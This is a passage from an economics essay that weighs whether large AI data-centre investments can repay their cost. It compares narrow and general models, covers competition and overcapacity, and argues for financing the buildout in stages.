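Barnett answered that critics were confusing explicit R&D with technological progress as a whole, which also depends on factories, equipment and ordinary labour. His reply is fair as a point about growth, but it does not settle how much capital should go to medical AI. A government that cares about health rather than revenue can reasonably pay for computing power that no company could make profitable. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wanted something close to this. According to Dubach's *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, he imagined a decade or two of careful international research while narrow tools such as AlphaFold delivered cures and new materials.

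Suppliers of general models also cannot collect all the benefits, and competition may make their share especially small. A patent stops rivals from selling the same drug, but rival developers can release a model that does the same office work for less. If s fell from 20% to 5%, general automation worth $5 trillion would repay only $830 billion. Wachter and Wachter add that companies racing for the same market may each build as though they will win most of it. If five developers each built enough to serve 30% of customers, the industry would have 50% more capacity than it needed.

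In *AI investors face a 'looming math problem,' warns top economist* (Pringle, 2026), Moody's economist Mark Zandi draws a similar lesson from the internet boom. He says investors were right about the internet's economic potential, but many still lost a lot of money. Internet users kept much of the value, and later companies collected much of the rest.

### One set of machines for many uses

Companies working on drugs, materials and software can share data centres by renting the same chips at different times, so a buildout could depend on a collection of narrow successes. If ten uses like the $50 billion example each had an independent 60% chance of success, at least four would succeed about 95% of the time, repaying at least $133 billion. A single general project with the same chance of success would repay nothing 40% of the time.

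If all ten uses rely on RL to improve the same base model, their results may not be independent, because a weakness in the method could harm all ten at once. Ten successes would also repay only $333 billion, and matching the general example would take 100. An investor with $20 billion might reasonably prefer a narrow project that will probably return $33 billion, but investors with $3 trillion cannot find enough such projects.

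General models may also take over narrow markets. FutureHouse's Robin already relied on general models, and Cursor moved towards broader training once it had more chips. If a general model can do a narrow job well enough, its owner earns extra revenue with little extra training, while the specialist loses its income. Revenue from the $50 billion market then helps repay the general buildout. A takeover is less likely where the specialist has something a general developer lacks, such as unpublished laboratory results, or sells similar quality at a much lower price, as Cursor did with Composer 2.5.

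### Building in stages

The 90% requirement assumes that investors commit all $3 trillion before they know whether general automation will work. If they could spend $500 billion first and the remaining $2.5 trillion only after it succeeded, a failure would cost them $500 billion instead of $3 trillion. The project would then break even with a 60% chance of success:

p × $3.33 trillion = $0.5 trillion + p × $2.5 trillion

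In Wachter and Wachter's model, companies that could adjust instantly would invest about $1.7 trillion in 2028 because another jump in AI productivity might be coming. In 2029 they would invest $5.8 trillion if the jump had arrived and only $0.7 trillion if it had not. A forecast that AI might need trillions of dollars later therefore justifies preparing, but not buying everything now.

Real companies cannot adjust so easily. A large site takes several years to build, and a developer that waits may lose customers to a rival that started earlier. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that builders increasingly use long leases, joint ventures and debt to pay for construction. These contracts let them build more, but they must keep paying even if demand is lower than expected. Another company may own the building and bear part of the loss, so the company that ordered it can look safer than the project is.

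The first stage should also test whether revenue continues to cover the yearly charge as prices fall. Strong sales during a chip shortage are weaker evidence, because they show that customers want AI but not how much they will pay once the data centres now under construction open. Builders can keep more freedom to change their plans by securing land and power early and ordering chips later, since computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's typical campus.
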